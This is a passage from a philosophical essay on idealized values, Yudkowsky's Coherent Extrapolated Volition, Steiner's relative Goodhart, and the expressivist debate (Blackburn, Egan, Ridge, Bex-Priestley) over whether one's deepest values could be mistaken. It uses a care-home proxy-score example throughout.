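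In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith explains why this problem recurs. He imagines a robot named Clippy, whose programmers have written an instruction to maximize paperclips in its "utility function slot". We could find out what Clippy values by reading the slot. We wouldn't need to idealize Clippy by making it more intelligent and better informed, though we could do that and check that the slot's contents stayed the same.

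Humans have no such slot. Our desires, beliefs and habits are messy, and idealization is supposed to turn them into something as definite as Clippy's instruction. On these theories, a person's values are whatever the right idealization procedure produces, so we can't identify that procedure by checking whether it preserves her values. Anti-realists also can't check the results against independent facts about value. Yet some procedures are clearly wrong. For example, enough rewiring of a man's brain could make him want to eat bricks, but nobody would conclude that he had valued eating bricks all along.

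More respectable procedures may give results almost as strange. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would need far more memory and intelligence than any human, so he imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, which compute something he can't explain to Carlsmith. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created Galaxy Joe, but he can't tell from this whether he would be discovering what he values or coming to value something else.

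Smaller changes raise the same question. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now considers the book brainwashing, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him the truth. We might say that an influence is illegitimate if it could have convinced him of anything, but people also grow attached to whatever town they are raised in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

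### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers whether one procedure might be right for everyone, regardless of their attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who had it would have nothing more to learn. But she might end up with different values if she learned the same things in a different order. Similar accidents often shape ordinary lives. A man meets a woman who loves the Stoics, moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends, and his values change in ways they wouldn't have if he had met someone else.

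Information also leaves some conflicts unresolved. If people can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, as Hume thought, then even someone who knew every fact couldn't work out from them how to weigh one such desire against another.

Many philosophers would resolve these conflicts by seeking reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgments about particular cases until they fit together. But there are many versions of this method, which differ in how much a simple principle counts against a strong intuition. Suppose Edith believes that people should live as they please, and also that she ought to stop her sister from drinking herself to death. She could give up either belief or add an exception to the principle. In science, we may have grounds for preferring simple theories if the truth is often simple. Anti-realists don't believe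 in an independent truth about value, so they can't defend simple principles in this way.

We could use whichever procedure the person herself favors, but she may be as conflicted about procedures as about everything else. It is also unclear why her views on procedure should overrule her other attitudes. If a man wants his colleague to suffer and wishes he didn't want this, he has two desires, and the second doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about the first. This approach also makes her infallible about procedures. Yet someone who discovers that her favorite way of reasoning would make her give up something she cherishes may decide that the way of reasoning is at fault.

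The remaining option is to use the procedure that her idealized self would favor. This is circular, because we need a procedure to tell us who her idealized self is. Requiring only that a procedure produce someone who endorses it is too weak a test, because a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help much. Carlsmith imagines asking what ten copies of himself would want after thinking for a thousand years, with ten more copies checking every step, but he sees no reason to stop there rather than ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

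Carlsmith concludes that idealization is unlikely to supply a single authoritative standard unless the idealizing procedures happen to converge. People can still be mistaken about means. If a man takes his dog to the park to make it happy, but the dog is a robot that feels nothing, he has made a mistake whichever procedure we prefer. People can also still consult imaginary wiser versions of themselves, as Carlsmith does. But they have to decide which ones to listen to, and he thinks that in deciding they partly create who they are. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self.

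Horne and Carlsmith both leave the choice among idealized selves to the actual person. Horne holds that the choice Greenie *would* make already settles what she has reason to do, so she can be wrong about it today. Carlsmith instead treats what she would choose as one more fact for her to respond to, and holds that nothing is settled until she responds.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an early proposal for making powerful AI safe, suggests that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's idealized wishes, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together.

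His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Hume could agree. But an AI with power over the whole future would also need to know what Fred would want, after years of learning and reflection, in matters he has never heard of.

Yudkowsky named three things that could make the answer unclear:

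- Spread is unpredictability. Whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on chance.
- Muddle is inconsistency. Fred might not want the banana if he got it, and complain if he didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. Galaxy Joe's mirrors would be at a very long distance from Joe.

Under the proposal, the AI would act only where idealized people's wishes cohered, and it would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely rather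 than guess.

Two days after writing these rules about agreement, he decided they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' procedure with a better one. He kept them in the essay but no longer assumed the AI should start with them.

Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure arises here too. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, but the AI needs an initial procedure to find out what that way is. He hoped that a satisfactory procedure could find the best one, but acknowledged that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different final procedures, each of which would be best by its own standard. If so, the programmers' choice of starting point would partly determine what the AI counted as humanity's wishes.

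### Goodhart's law without true values

Researchers who study AI systems that learn human values often use Goodhart's law to warn that optimization will make the values an AI has learned diverge from people's true values, V. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts, Steiner argues that humans have no V. A person is a physical system, and to work out what she wants, we have to decide what to do when she says different things at different times and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never faced. Different reasonable decisions lead to different values.

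Steiner calls the usual picture Absolute Goodhart and proposes replacing it with Relative Goodhart, in which we compare one way of inferring a person's values only with other ways. Optimization goes wrong when it leads to an outcome that looks wonderful according to one model of the person and bad according to other reasonable models.

Suppose an AI has ten models of Edith's taste in food. Nine predict that she would rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10, and the tenth predicts 1,000 out of 10. The average prediction is 101.8, so an AI that maximized the average would choose this meal over one that all ten models predict she would rate at 9. Averaging would be reasonable if one of the models were true and the AI didn't know which. Steiner denies that any of them is the true one, so the AI is free to give more weight to the pessimistic models, and he thinks people would want it to.

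That last claim concerns what Steiner calls meta-preferences, which include people's preferences about how others model them and resolve conflicts among their desires. Someone who likes both dancing and sugar wouldn't want an AI to conclude that he should stop dancing and stay at home eating sugar. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post in the series, Steiner lists several ways an AI can go wrong even if people have no true values. It can model people in a way they disapprove of, resolve disagreements between models in a way they dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences.

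Steiner admits that this is self-referential, since the AI has to model people to learn how they want it to model them, but he thinks this is acceptable. Carlsmith's doubts about relying on actual attitudes apply here, because people's meta-preferences can conflict and be ill-considered. Steiner can accept this more easily than Yudkowsky because he doesn't expect a unique answer. He wants an AI to land somewhere in the "fuzzy blob" of values that we could reasonably attribute to people.

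A commenter on Steiner's first post replied that Goodhart arguments don't need true values to exist. These arguments assume true values as the best case, to show that optimizing a proxy is dangerous even then. The commenter argued that the difficulty remains without true values, and may get worse.

This is right about how the arguments work, since a researcher can assume V without believing in it. But it doesn't follow that a given proxy has still failed once we give up V, because a proxy that misses one reasonable standard may meet another. To show that it has failed, we would have to repeat the argument with each reasonable standard in place of V.

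### Failure under every admissible idealization

Carlsmith suggests that a person's idealized selves could agree on enough to make consulting them worthwhile. His own might disagree about a great deal, but none of the remotely plausible ones would want him to devote himself to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake for him. We can treat vague words similarly. People disagree about how little hair a man must have to be bald, but a man with no hair at all is bald wherever we draw the line.

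An idealization is admissible here if it is a reasonable way of improving a person's attitudes. We can then say that a proxy has definitely made things worse for her if the result ranks below the starting point under every admissible idealization, and definitely made things better if it ranks above the starting point under every one. If the rankings conflict, the proxy has neither definitely made things worse nor definitely made them better.

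Suppose Edith has three admissible idealized selves, who all end up with the same information. One begins by joining a choir, another by spending a month alone with her books, and a third by having long talks with her daughter. They rank three homes as follows.

| Home | Choir first | Books first | Daughter first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home as it was | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| The home that hides the canceled physiotherapy | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
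| The home with group activities all day | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

If the manager maximizes the satisfaction score, he gets the home that hides the canceled physiotherapy. All three idealizations rank it below the home as it was, so the score has definitely failed Edith. If he maximizes the hours of activity per resident instead, he gets the home with group activities all day, which leaves little time for reading or family visits. One idealization ranks this home first, another second and another third. Only the one that ranks it first places it above the home as it was, so the activity target has neither definitely failed nor definitely succeeded.

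The result of a majority vote can depend on how finely we divide the idealizations. As we have counted them, the activity target loses by two votes to one. But if Edith could have joined either of two choirs, and we counted these as separate idealizations with the same ranking, the vote would be tied. A unanimous verdict doesn't change when we divide the idealizations differently, as long as their rankings stay the same.

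The rankings that all three idealized selves share form an incomplete order, and Neth found that such an order can be enough to show that a proxy has failed. The three can even agree that a home is less good than it could have been without agreeing on what would have been better. One might want more music, another more quiet and the third more visits. Each would then rank some affordable home above the present one, although there might be no home that all three preferred to it.

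These verdicts depend on which idealizations we admit. If we included an Edith who had been through a program that made her want whatever the home provided, the home could never definitely fail her. We can exclude that Edith if the program relied on falsehoods, or if the actual Edith would object to anyone treating the result as her own wish. Carlsmith's novel passes the first test, but a reader might be unsure about the second, so some cases will be borderline. A borderline idealized Edith matters only if she would disagree when all the others agree. In the case of concealment, she would have to know that the home had caused Edith to lose the use of her legs and had hidden this from her, and still prefer that home.

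An anti-realist who adopts this standard can therefore still count misreport and concealment as failures, except in unusual cases. But she has to give up the idea that there is always one best home for Edith, along with any exact measure of how far the present home falls short. The owners need neither of these to decide whether to dismiss a manager who lied about physiotherapy. Lacking them would be a much bigger problem for an AI that had to choose one future for everyone, because the idealizations would disagree on many of the questions it faced.

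If we can reasonably idealize the residents either as they are now or as they were before the program, their idealized selves may disagree about reshaping. In the case of informed contentment, no idealized version of Edith that she would accept would condemn her life in the armchair. If we also count versions she rejects, some may condemn it, but the ones she accepts still would not, so the home has not definitely failed her.

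## How expressivists explain the thought that one may be wrong

Suppose Edith's daughter accepts that every informed version of her mother would choose the armchair. She may still think it a poor way to live, and wonder whether she is wrong. Ayer could explain her low opinion as an attitude, but he could explain her doubt only as a search for a factual mistake or an inconsistency.

Later expressivists have tried to give a better account of the thought that one may be wrong. If "cruelty is wrong" expresses an attitude toward cruelty, they need to say what state of mind "I may be wrong about cruelty" expresses. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* (2020) gives the example of Ava, a student who has written a term paper arguing that eating meat is wrong. She believes her conclusion but adds that she might be mistaken, because she knows that many intelligent people reject it. Ava doesn't seem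 confused, so a theory of value judgments should be able to make sense of her remark.

### Quasi-realism and plans

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism starts only with people's attitudes. Ridge (2003) explains in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists* that the quasi-realist wants to "earn" the right to talk like a realist.

In Allan Gibbard's version of expressivism, to think that the home ought to reopen the garden is roughly to plan to reopen it if one is in the owners' position. The daughter will never own the home, but she can still plan what she would do if she did.

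Plans suit this purpose because they conflict in the way beliefs do. As Beddor points out, someone can want to spend all afternoon at the library and also want to stay home all day, but she can't coherently plan to do both. The daughter's plan for running the home conflicts with the manager's, so they disagree even though neither is reporting an attitude. This answers Moore's objection to simple subjectivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, most philosophers in this tradition now apply their theory to evaluative judgments in general, so the theory should cover "this home is worse" as well as "sedating people is wrong".

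Expressivists also have to explain sentences that contain a value word without expressing the attitude it usually expresses. An owner who says "if sedating the residents is wrong, the manager should go" need not disapprove of sedating them. But if she later decides that it is wrong, she can validly conclude that he should go, so "wrong" must mean the same thing in the conditional and in her later judgment. Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem.

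Gibbard answers it by imagining pairs, each made up of a complete description of the facts and a plan for every situation. The owner's "if" sentence rules out every pair whose plan forbids the sedation but keeps the manager. Deciding that sedation is wrong rules out every pair whose plan allows it, so in every remaining pair the plan is to dismiss the manager.

### What error is, and what it is to worry about it

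Blackburn treats the question of what a mistake is separately from the question of what it is to worry about making one.

Blackburn's account of mistakes is deflationary, in that calling a claim true adds nothing to making the claim. Someone who says "It is true that sedating the residents is wrong" claims no more than someone who says "Sedating the residents is wrong". The judgment that sedating them is wrong is therefore mistaken if and only if sedating them isn't wrong. Blackburn admits that he is "not very forthcoming" about what moral error is beyond this.

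Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, explains why the deflationary account isn't enough to make sense of doubt. If Ava thinks eating meat is wrong, the account lets her say that this is true and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken. But these claims only restate her original opinion, and they don't explain what she is thinking when she wonders whether she is the one who is mistaken.

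Blackburn explains the thought that one may be wrong in terms of qualities he admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He knows that other people form bad opinions because they lack some of these, and he thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself. To worry that he is wrong is to worry that his opinion comes from a similar defect.

The daughter may not know what an afternoon is like for an eighty-year-old. She may have failed to imagine how tiring the choir is, or she may have picked up her contempt for television from friends she wanted to impress. If she thinks her opinion would change if she corrected these defects, she has a reason to doubt it now.

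She has to rely on some of her values while examining others. Blackburn borrows an image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors repairing a ship at sea. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. The daughter can rely on her dislike of snobbery to examine her contempt for television. Later she might ask whether her dislike of snobbery makes her too ready to accept anything her mother enjoys. Gamester prefers this picture to a hierarchy in which each value is checked against a higher one, because the values at the top could not be checked against anything.

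Blackburn compares value with the probability of a single event. Suppose a nurse puts the chance that Edith will fall this winter at 20 percent. Whether or not Edith falls, the outcome won't show that 20 percent was wrong. Some philosophers doubt that there is any further fact for the figure to match. They think the nurse is expressing her degree of confidence, which also shows in the precautions she takes. But she can still worry that 20 percent is wrong, because she hasn't checked Edith's eyesight or has let one memorable accident influence her. If she then learns that Edith takes a sedative, she may raise the figure to 50 percent and say that her earlier one was too low. She can do all this without a theory of what makes a probability correct, and Blackburn thinks the same is true of value.

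The comparison has a limit. A nurse who makes hundreds of forecasts can check whether about a fifth of the residents she gave a 20 percent chance of falling did fall, but the daughter has no comparable way to check her record on how people should live.

Beddor, following Mark Schroeder, raises a linguistic problem for Blackburn's account. On that account, "it might not be wrong to eat meat" seems equivalent to "I might not disapprove of eating meat if I were improved". But expressivists insist that "it is not wrong to eat meat" is *not* equivalent to "I would not disapprove of eating meat if I were improved", because only the second describes the speaker's psychology. It would be strange if adding "might" to two sentences with different meanings gave them the same meaning.

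### The missing dimension

In *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2002), Michael Smith argues that attitudes are too simple to account for moral doubt, because value judgments vary in certainty, in importance and in how stable they are when a person learns more. Makins illustrates the first two differences in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021). He is more certain that he should save a drowning child than that he should give most of his wealth to development charities. He is equally certain that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but he thinks torture is much worse.

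Desires, by contrast, seem to vary only in strength and stability. If strength stands for either importance or certainty, nothing is left to stand for the other.

This affects decisions about proxies. Suppose a care home could raise its score by canceling outings, and its owners value that benefit at 1. One owner is certain that canceling them would be a loss of 2. Another is 80 percent sure that it would be no loss and 20 percent sure that it would be a loss of 10. If they weigh possible losses by their confidence in them, both expect a loss of 2, so both should keep the outings. But the second owner has a reason to think longer. If she could settle the question, there is an 80 percent chance that she would find the outings don't matter and gain 1 by canceling them, so settling it is worth 0.8 to her and nothing to the first owner. If we knew only that each owner's attitude to outings had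 a strength of 2, we couldn't tell which of them should investigate.

### Improved selves and ideal advisers

Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies that a value judgment can combine a desire with an ordinary belief. He wants to act as a cleverer, fully informed Lenman would want him to, and he has beliefs about what this improved Lenman would want. His certainty that he ought to do something is his confidence that the improved Lenman would want him to do it. The importance he gives to doing it is how strongly he thinks the improved Lenman would want it. For example, he is quite sure that the improved Lenman would want him to quit smoking, but has no idea whether the improved Lenman would think he should be married by now.

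Ridge's 2003 reply is similar, but it refers to an ideal adviser, and each speaker's attitudes determine what counts as ideal. He mentions the Muggletonians, a religious sect who thought reason and knowledge were harmful. According to the philosopher Richard Holton, they would have regarded their fully informed selves as more like Satan than good advisers. On Ridge's view, they could still make value judgments, because they had a different adviser in mind.

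This does not explain how someone can be unsure what makes an adviser ideal. Ridge answered that the problem affects only a narrow range of philosophical questions, and that ordinary talk of certainty may not apply to them. But the daughter's doubt could be about one of these questions. She might know what an adviser who valued an active life would say about her mother, and what one who valued people's own choices would say, but not know which to trust.

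Fifteen years later, Ridge (2018) criticized accounts like Lenman's for making certainty too intellectual in *Normative certitude for expressivists*. People can be more or less sure that lying is wrong even if they have never considered how well their opinions would survive improvement.

### Degrees of being for something

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, instead adds a second attitude, which he borrows from Schroeder, who had used it to deal with the part of the Frege–Geach problem that concerns "not". On a simple expressivist view, to think that sedating residents is wrong is to disapprove of it. A report of that judgment has three places for "not", but the simple view can explain only two of the resulting reports. Schroeder says that a person who thinks sedation is wrong is *for* blaming people who do it, which allows him to explain the third.

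| What she thinks | Simple view | Schroeder's view |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't think sedating them is wrong | She doesn't disapprove of sedating them | She isn't for blaming people for it |
| She thinks not sedating them is wrong | She disapproves of not sedating them | She is for blaming people for not doing it |
| She thinks sedating them is not wrong | ? | She is for not blaming people for it |

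Sepielli uses the two attitudes to answer Smith. Certainty is how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is how severe the blame would be. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, illustrate this with a person who is strongly for mildly blaming people who don't pay their taxes, and only weakly for severely blaming people who eat factory-farmed chicken. She is sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong and suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one.

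But Bykvist and Olson argue that being for something is the wrong sort of state to explain degrees of certainty. If a woman becomes depressed, she may be less strongly for praising charity work, along with everything else. On Sepielli's account, she has then become less certain that charity is right, though her opinion may not have changed. In another of their examples, a demon threatens to torture a man's family unless he is for praising a practice. The threat gives him an excellent reason to be for praising it, but no reason to become more confident that it is right.

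Bykvist and Olson also doubt that being for something has a maximum strength. Nobody can be more than completely certain, but however much someone wants a thing, we can imagine her wanting it more. Sepielli sets the maximum by saying that everyone should be fully for either blaming or not blaming, just as everyone should be certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong. Bykvist and Olson object that a person would then have to favor this alternative, which holds whatever she does, more strongly than almost anything she cares about. By the same reasoning, she could favor being either happy or not happy more strongly than being happy.

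### Bets and plans

In his 2018 paper, Ridge gives up the search for more structure in attitudes. Philosophers often understand confidence in an ordinary belief through the bets a person would accept, where a bet is any action whose payoff depends on whether the belief is true. A man who crosses at a red light, for example, is betting that the drivers will stop. Ridge thinks an expressivist can understand confidence in a value judgment in the same way.

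It is hard to see how anyone could win a bet on whether lying is wrong, so Ridge imagines a person who believes in karma. She thinks that if lying is wrong, she will lose things she wants because of her lies. Suppose she would gain 1 unit of what she wants from a certain lie if lying is not wrong, and lose 9 units if it is. If she is indifferent between telling the lie and keeping quiet, her confidence that lying is wrong is 10 percent. People who don't believe in karma may still care about doing the right thing, whatever that turns out to be, so they too have something to lose. Ridge assumes that quasi-realists have some other way to make sense of beliefs like "if lying is wrong, I will suffer for it". In *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020) argue that his account still faces severe difficulties, which don't arise for philosophers who take value judgments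 to be ordinary beliefs.

In Beddor's view, someone who says "it might be raining" expresses some credence, or degree of confidence, that it is raining. She isn't describing her evidence or anything else. So when Ava says that she might be mistaken about meat, she expresses some credence that eating it isn't wrong. This avoids the language problem in Blackburn's account, because "might" has the same function in both sentences and neither has to mention an improved self.

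Beddor then has to say what moral credence is, and he combines Sepielli's idea with Gibbard's. Ava's confidence that eating meat is wrong is the degree to which she plans to blame people for eating it, and she can plan severe or mild blame. He offers two ways of understanding degrees of planning:

- A plan may be a belief about what one will do that also disposes one to try to do it. If Ava's plan to blame meat eaters has a degree of 0.8, she has a credence of 0.8 that she will blame them, and this credence guides her actions.
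- A plan may be a set of dispositions, such as to look for means and to avoid reopening the question. A degree of 0.8 then means that she would show these dispositions in 80 percent of the relevant situations.

Bykvist and Olson had doubted that intentions come in degrees, and Beddor's proposals partly answer them. But depression remains a problem for these proposals. If Ava becomes too listless to blame anyone, and knows it, her plan seems to weaken in both senses, while her opinion of meat may be as firm as before.

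His account does help with a doubt that no further information would remove. Beddor imagines Ava choosing between becoming a surgeon and a philosopher. She could know every descriptive fact about the two careers and still feel torn. Edith's daughter could likewise know everything about her mother's life and be only partly committed to a plan that rules out such a life for herself.

Makins thinks that Smith was wrong about desires. In Plato's *Republic*, Leontius badly wants to look at some corpses but is also disgusted and wants to look away. On a single scale from wanting to not wanting, he would appear in the middle, along with someone who doesn't care. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately, which distinguishes ambivalence from indifference. Makins suggests that if moral judgments are attitudes, moral doubt is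 ambivalence of this kind. This account needs no extra theoretical apparatus, but a person can be ambivalent without being in doubt. A woman who has promised to visit both her mother and a sick friend on the same afternoon may feel pulled both ways while being certain that she owes each of them a visit.

*Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty* (2024) criticizes Beddor's newer proposal that a moral attitude consists of a relation between a person's factual beliefs and her actual desires. The objection is that if she knew both, she would already know what ought to be the case and would have nothing left to be unsure about. Expressivists have found several ways to separate certainty from importance, but each seems to measure something slightly different from how sure a person is.

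### "The score rose and things got worse"

An expressivist who believes that the care home's score rose while the home got worse can say so and call it true. She isn't reporting her own disapproval, so she doesn't have to defend her claim with evidence about herself. Beddor notes that a brain scan could give someone a reason to believe that she disapproves of stealing, but not that stealing is wrong. Similarly, the daughter will point to the locked garden and her mother's weak legs, not to her own feelings about them. For Blackburn, even a change in her attitudes need not change what she now says about the home.

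But "things got worse" is itself a value judgment, so no neutral measurement can settle whether it is true. If the owners measured how far the residents walk and how many visitors they have, the manager could accept every figure and still call the home a success, because he doesn't think walking and visitors matter much. If the owners replaced his score with a better one, they would have to decide what made it better, which is another value judgment.

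The same applies to Neth's premise of Actual Balance. On Gibbard's view, an owner who accepts this premise about outings has, roughly, a plan to keep the present home rather than accept any affordable home without outings. This plan supplies the ranking the premise needs, even though nobody has a plan for every choice.

An expressivist can therefore condemn the home in all four cases, including informed contentment, if her own values lead her to. She is judging how the residents' lives are going, but by her standards rather than theirs. If the manager says that the home has succeeded, each can say that the other is wrong. Neither can settle the matter by appealing to expressivism, because it is a theory of what they are doing when they disagree.

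### What a proxy's designer can aim at

A designer may object that this doesn't tell her what to aim for. If she asks what her score should track, the expressivist answers that it should track how well the residents live. If she asks what makes that answer right, the expressivist makes another value judgment. Gamester makes a similar complaint about expressivists who treat every question about correctness as another question about what is right or wrong. He is puzzled about how an attitude could be correct, and an answer that only expresses another attitude leaves him "just a bit dizzier".

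Expressivists can reply that people still have ways to improve their judgment. Before the owners tie a bonus to the score, they can spend a week in the lounge, find out what the medication does, and ask whether they would accept such a home for their own parents. When the score rises, they can look at what the manager changed to raise it and ask the same questions again. If they are unsure whether outings matter, they can avoid offering a bonus large enough to make the manager cancel them. The owners can do all this without first defining a good home, just as the nurse could improve her forecast without defining probability.

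A realist designer would have to do much the same, since she has no instrument that detects value either. She can add that she is trying to discover something independent of her attitudes, while the expressivist can say only that she is trying to reach opinions she would still hold if she were better informed, more sensitive and more imaginative. The expressivist's choice of what counts as an improvement also expresses her values. An owner who admired only decisiveness might count a week in the lounge as a waste of time, and she could criticize him only by relying on values he doesn't share.

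This reply works as long as the designer can think of some improvement that might change her mind. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), argues that it fails for a value that would survive every such improvement.

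## Whether an expressivist can think their deepest values mistaken

Blackburn holds that doubting an opinion means worrying that some improvement would overturn it. If he is right, Edith's daughter seems unable to doubt an opinion of hers that no improvement would overturn, even if it is wrong. Yet she could easily think that someone else's opinion of this kind was wrong.

### Egan's argument

Egan calls a judgment stable if its holder would keep it through every change that she would count as an improvement. A fundamental error is a stable judgment that is mistaken. His argument has six steps:

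1. On Blackburn's account, to think that my judgment may be mistaken is to think that some improvement might lead me to give it up.
2. The improvements in question are the changes that I would count as improvements.
3. If my judgment is stable, none of those changes would lead me to give it up.
4. So I can't coherently think that a judgment of mine is both stable and mistaken. I know in advance, without examining any of my values, that none of them is a fundamental error.
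5. I can think that your stable judgment is mistaken, because you may have poor standards for what counts as an improvement.
6. So you can make a kind of mistake that I know I can't make.

The changes may come in a series, and a person's standards may shift along the way. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, considers judging the whole series by her current standards or by her final ones, but he prefers to judge each change by the standards she has at the time. If a judgment survives every series of that kind, she has no rational way to abandon it.

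In *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, Bex-Priestley (2018) describes a line of imaginary people. He would most like to have the information and sensitivity of Irene. Irene would rather be like Jon, and Jon would rather be like Karen. The line may end with Edna, who would change nothing about herself, but it may also go on forever or lead back to Irene. Bex-Priestley thinks it was wrong to invade Iraq in 2003, and this judgment is stable if everyone he could reach in this way would agree.

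The guarantee in step 4 is awkward for Blackburn, who had said it would be smug to exempt himself from the defects he sees in others. It is also arbitrary, since the daughter has it only because the judgment is hers, not because she is well informed or kind. A manager who accepts the same theory has one too. If they have opposite stable judgments about the sedative, each can be sure in advance that the other is wrong. Ridge doubts that this is coherent once each realizes the other can reason the same way.

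The guarantee also threatens the whole quasi-realist project. A realist can say that one of her deepest convictions may be wrong in a way she could never discover. Ridge reports that Derek Parfit and Thomas Scanlon endorsed versions of Egan's objection.

### Blackburn's two principles

In 2009 Blackburn replied that Egan had run together two principles:

- (I) If nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine one of my settled judgments, that judgment is true.
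- (M) If nothing that I could *recognize* as an improvement would undermine it, that judgment is true.

He accepts (I) and rejects (M). Egan's argument needs (M), which comes in at step 2.

(M) is unattractive because it favors dogmatists. Suppose one of the home's owners admires only decisiveness. He regards second thoughts and talks with the residents as weakness, so nothing he would call an improvement would change his approval of the sedative. By (M), his approval is correct. The fewer changes a person counted as improvements, the more of her opinions would be true. (I) doesn't protect his approval in this way, because listening to the residents might improve him whatever he thinks of it. The daughter can worry that she is a dogmatist too.

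Beddor thinks this reply has a serious problem. Blackburn adds that replacing a false belief with the truth is an improvement. That makes (I) safe, since no false belief could then survive every improvement. But then worrying that I am wrong means worrying that I would change my mind if I improved, where improving includes ceasing to be wrong. This account doesn't explain what the worry is.

Sebastian Köhler made a related criticism in 2015, which Bex-Priestley sets out. Expressivists need to describe the state of mind of someone who thinks "my judgment is stable, but it may be mistaken", and Blackburn doesn't do so. For an expressivist, thinking that a change is an improvement is approving of it. So the daughter would have to believe that some changes she approves of might overturn her opinion, and also that no change she approves of would overturn it.

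This leaves Blackburn some room, because people can admire a quality without recognizing it. The daughter admires sensitivity, but she may be too insensitive to see that a certain change would give her more of it. She can then fear that a change of a kind she admires would overturn her opinion, even though she would refuse that change if offered it. But suppose she would recognize every change of a kind she admires, and her opinion would survive them all. Then she cannot use Blackburn's distinction to make sense of the thought that her opinion may be wrong.

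### "Would" and "could"

Ridge also thinks that Blackburn left the problem unsolved. In his own solution, he points out that he can accept both "If I dropped this pen, it would fall" and "I might drop this pen and it might not fall". The first concerns only circumstances close to the actual ones, while the second covers everything he hasn't ruled out with certainty, including a fairy who keeps the pen in the air. Similarly, the daughter can believe that her opinion would survive every improvement and still admit a remote chance that it wouldn't.

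An expressivist might instead be certain that no possible improvement could change her mind about a value judgment. Ridge calls such a judgment hyper-stable, and he concedes that if she thought her judgment was hyper-stable, she would have to think it immune from error. But he says she would already be smug, whatever her theory of ethics. He is very confident that pleasure is sometimes good as an end, but he can't be certain, since some very able philosophers argue that nothing is good at all.

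Gamester objects that Ridge has made sense of the wrong thought. The table shows three thoughts the daughter might have and whether she can coherently have each one if doubting a judgment means fearing that it is unstable.

| What the daughter thinks | Coherent? |
|---|---|
| My opinion would survive every improvement. But it might not, so it might be mistaken. | Yes |
| It might be that my opinion would survive every improvement *and* is mistaken. | No |
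| It might be that the manager's opinion would survive everything he counts as an improvement *and* is mistaken. | Yes |

Ridge has shown that she can think the first. Egan objects that she can think the third about the manager but not the second about herself. Similarly, we can allow that the pen might not fall, but not that it might both fall and not fall.

Bex-Priestley makes a similar point with a conditional, "if my judgment is stable, then it is true". The daughter only has to allow that one of her judgments may be stable and ask what would follow. Ridge had anticipated something like this. He imagined a future self whose judgment had become hyper-stable, and answered that he could still find that dogmatic self mistaken by his present standards. He is right about the future self, but Bex-Priestley's conditional is about the judgments and standards a person has now.

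### Accepting the asymmetry

Bex-Priestley concludes that no expressivist can coherently believe she might be fundamentally mistaken, and that quasi-realism as Blackburn first described it has failed. He remains an expressivist and sees three ways to restore consistency. Expressivists can hope that everyone would eventually agree, so that even a coherent Caligula would give up torture after enough changes he welcomed. They can make truth relative, so that Caligula's judgments are correct for him. Or they can accept that they have a guarantee against fundamental error that Caligula lacks. Bex-Priestley chooses the third because he can't bring himself to say that Caligula speaks the truth.

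He argues that this makes little difference in practice. He can still doubt every one of his judgments, since he doesn't know which he would keep if he improved. He also believes that other people can find the moral truth as well as he can, and has never met anyone he thought was cut off from it. But he knows this only from experience, and has to check it even for his own past and future selves. He gives up only the thought that he himself is permanently cut off from the truth. He counts this as a gain, because a realist has to explain why she, rather than Caligula, has the faculties that detect moral facts.

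Gamester thinks Bex-Priestley is half right. If the manager is less informed and imaginative than the daughter, she has a reason to think he is open to errors that she isn't. But if her mother's outlook is no worse than hers by the daughter's own standards, nothing favors the daughter's judgment over her mother's except that it is her own, and Egan's objection stands.

### Whether the asymmetry is smug

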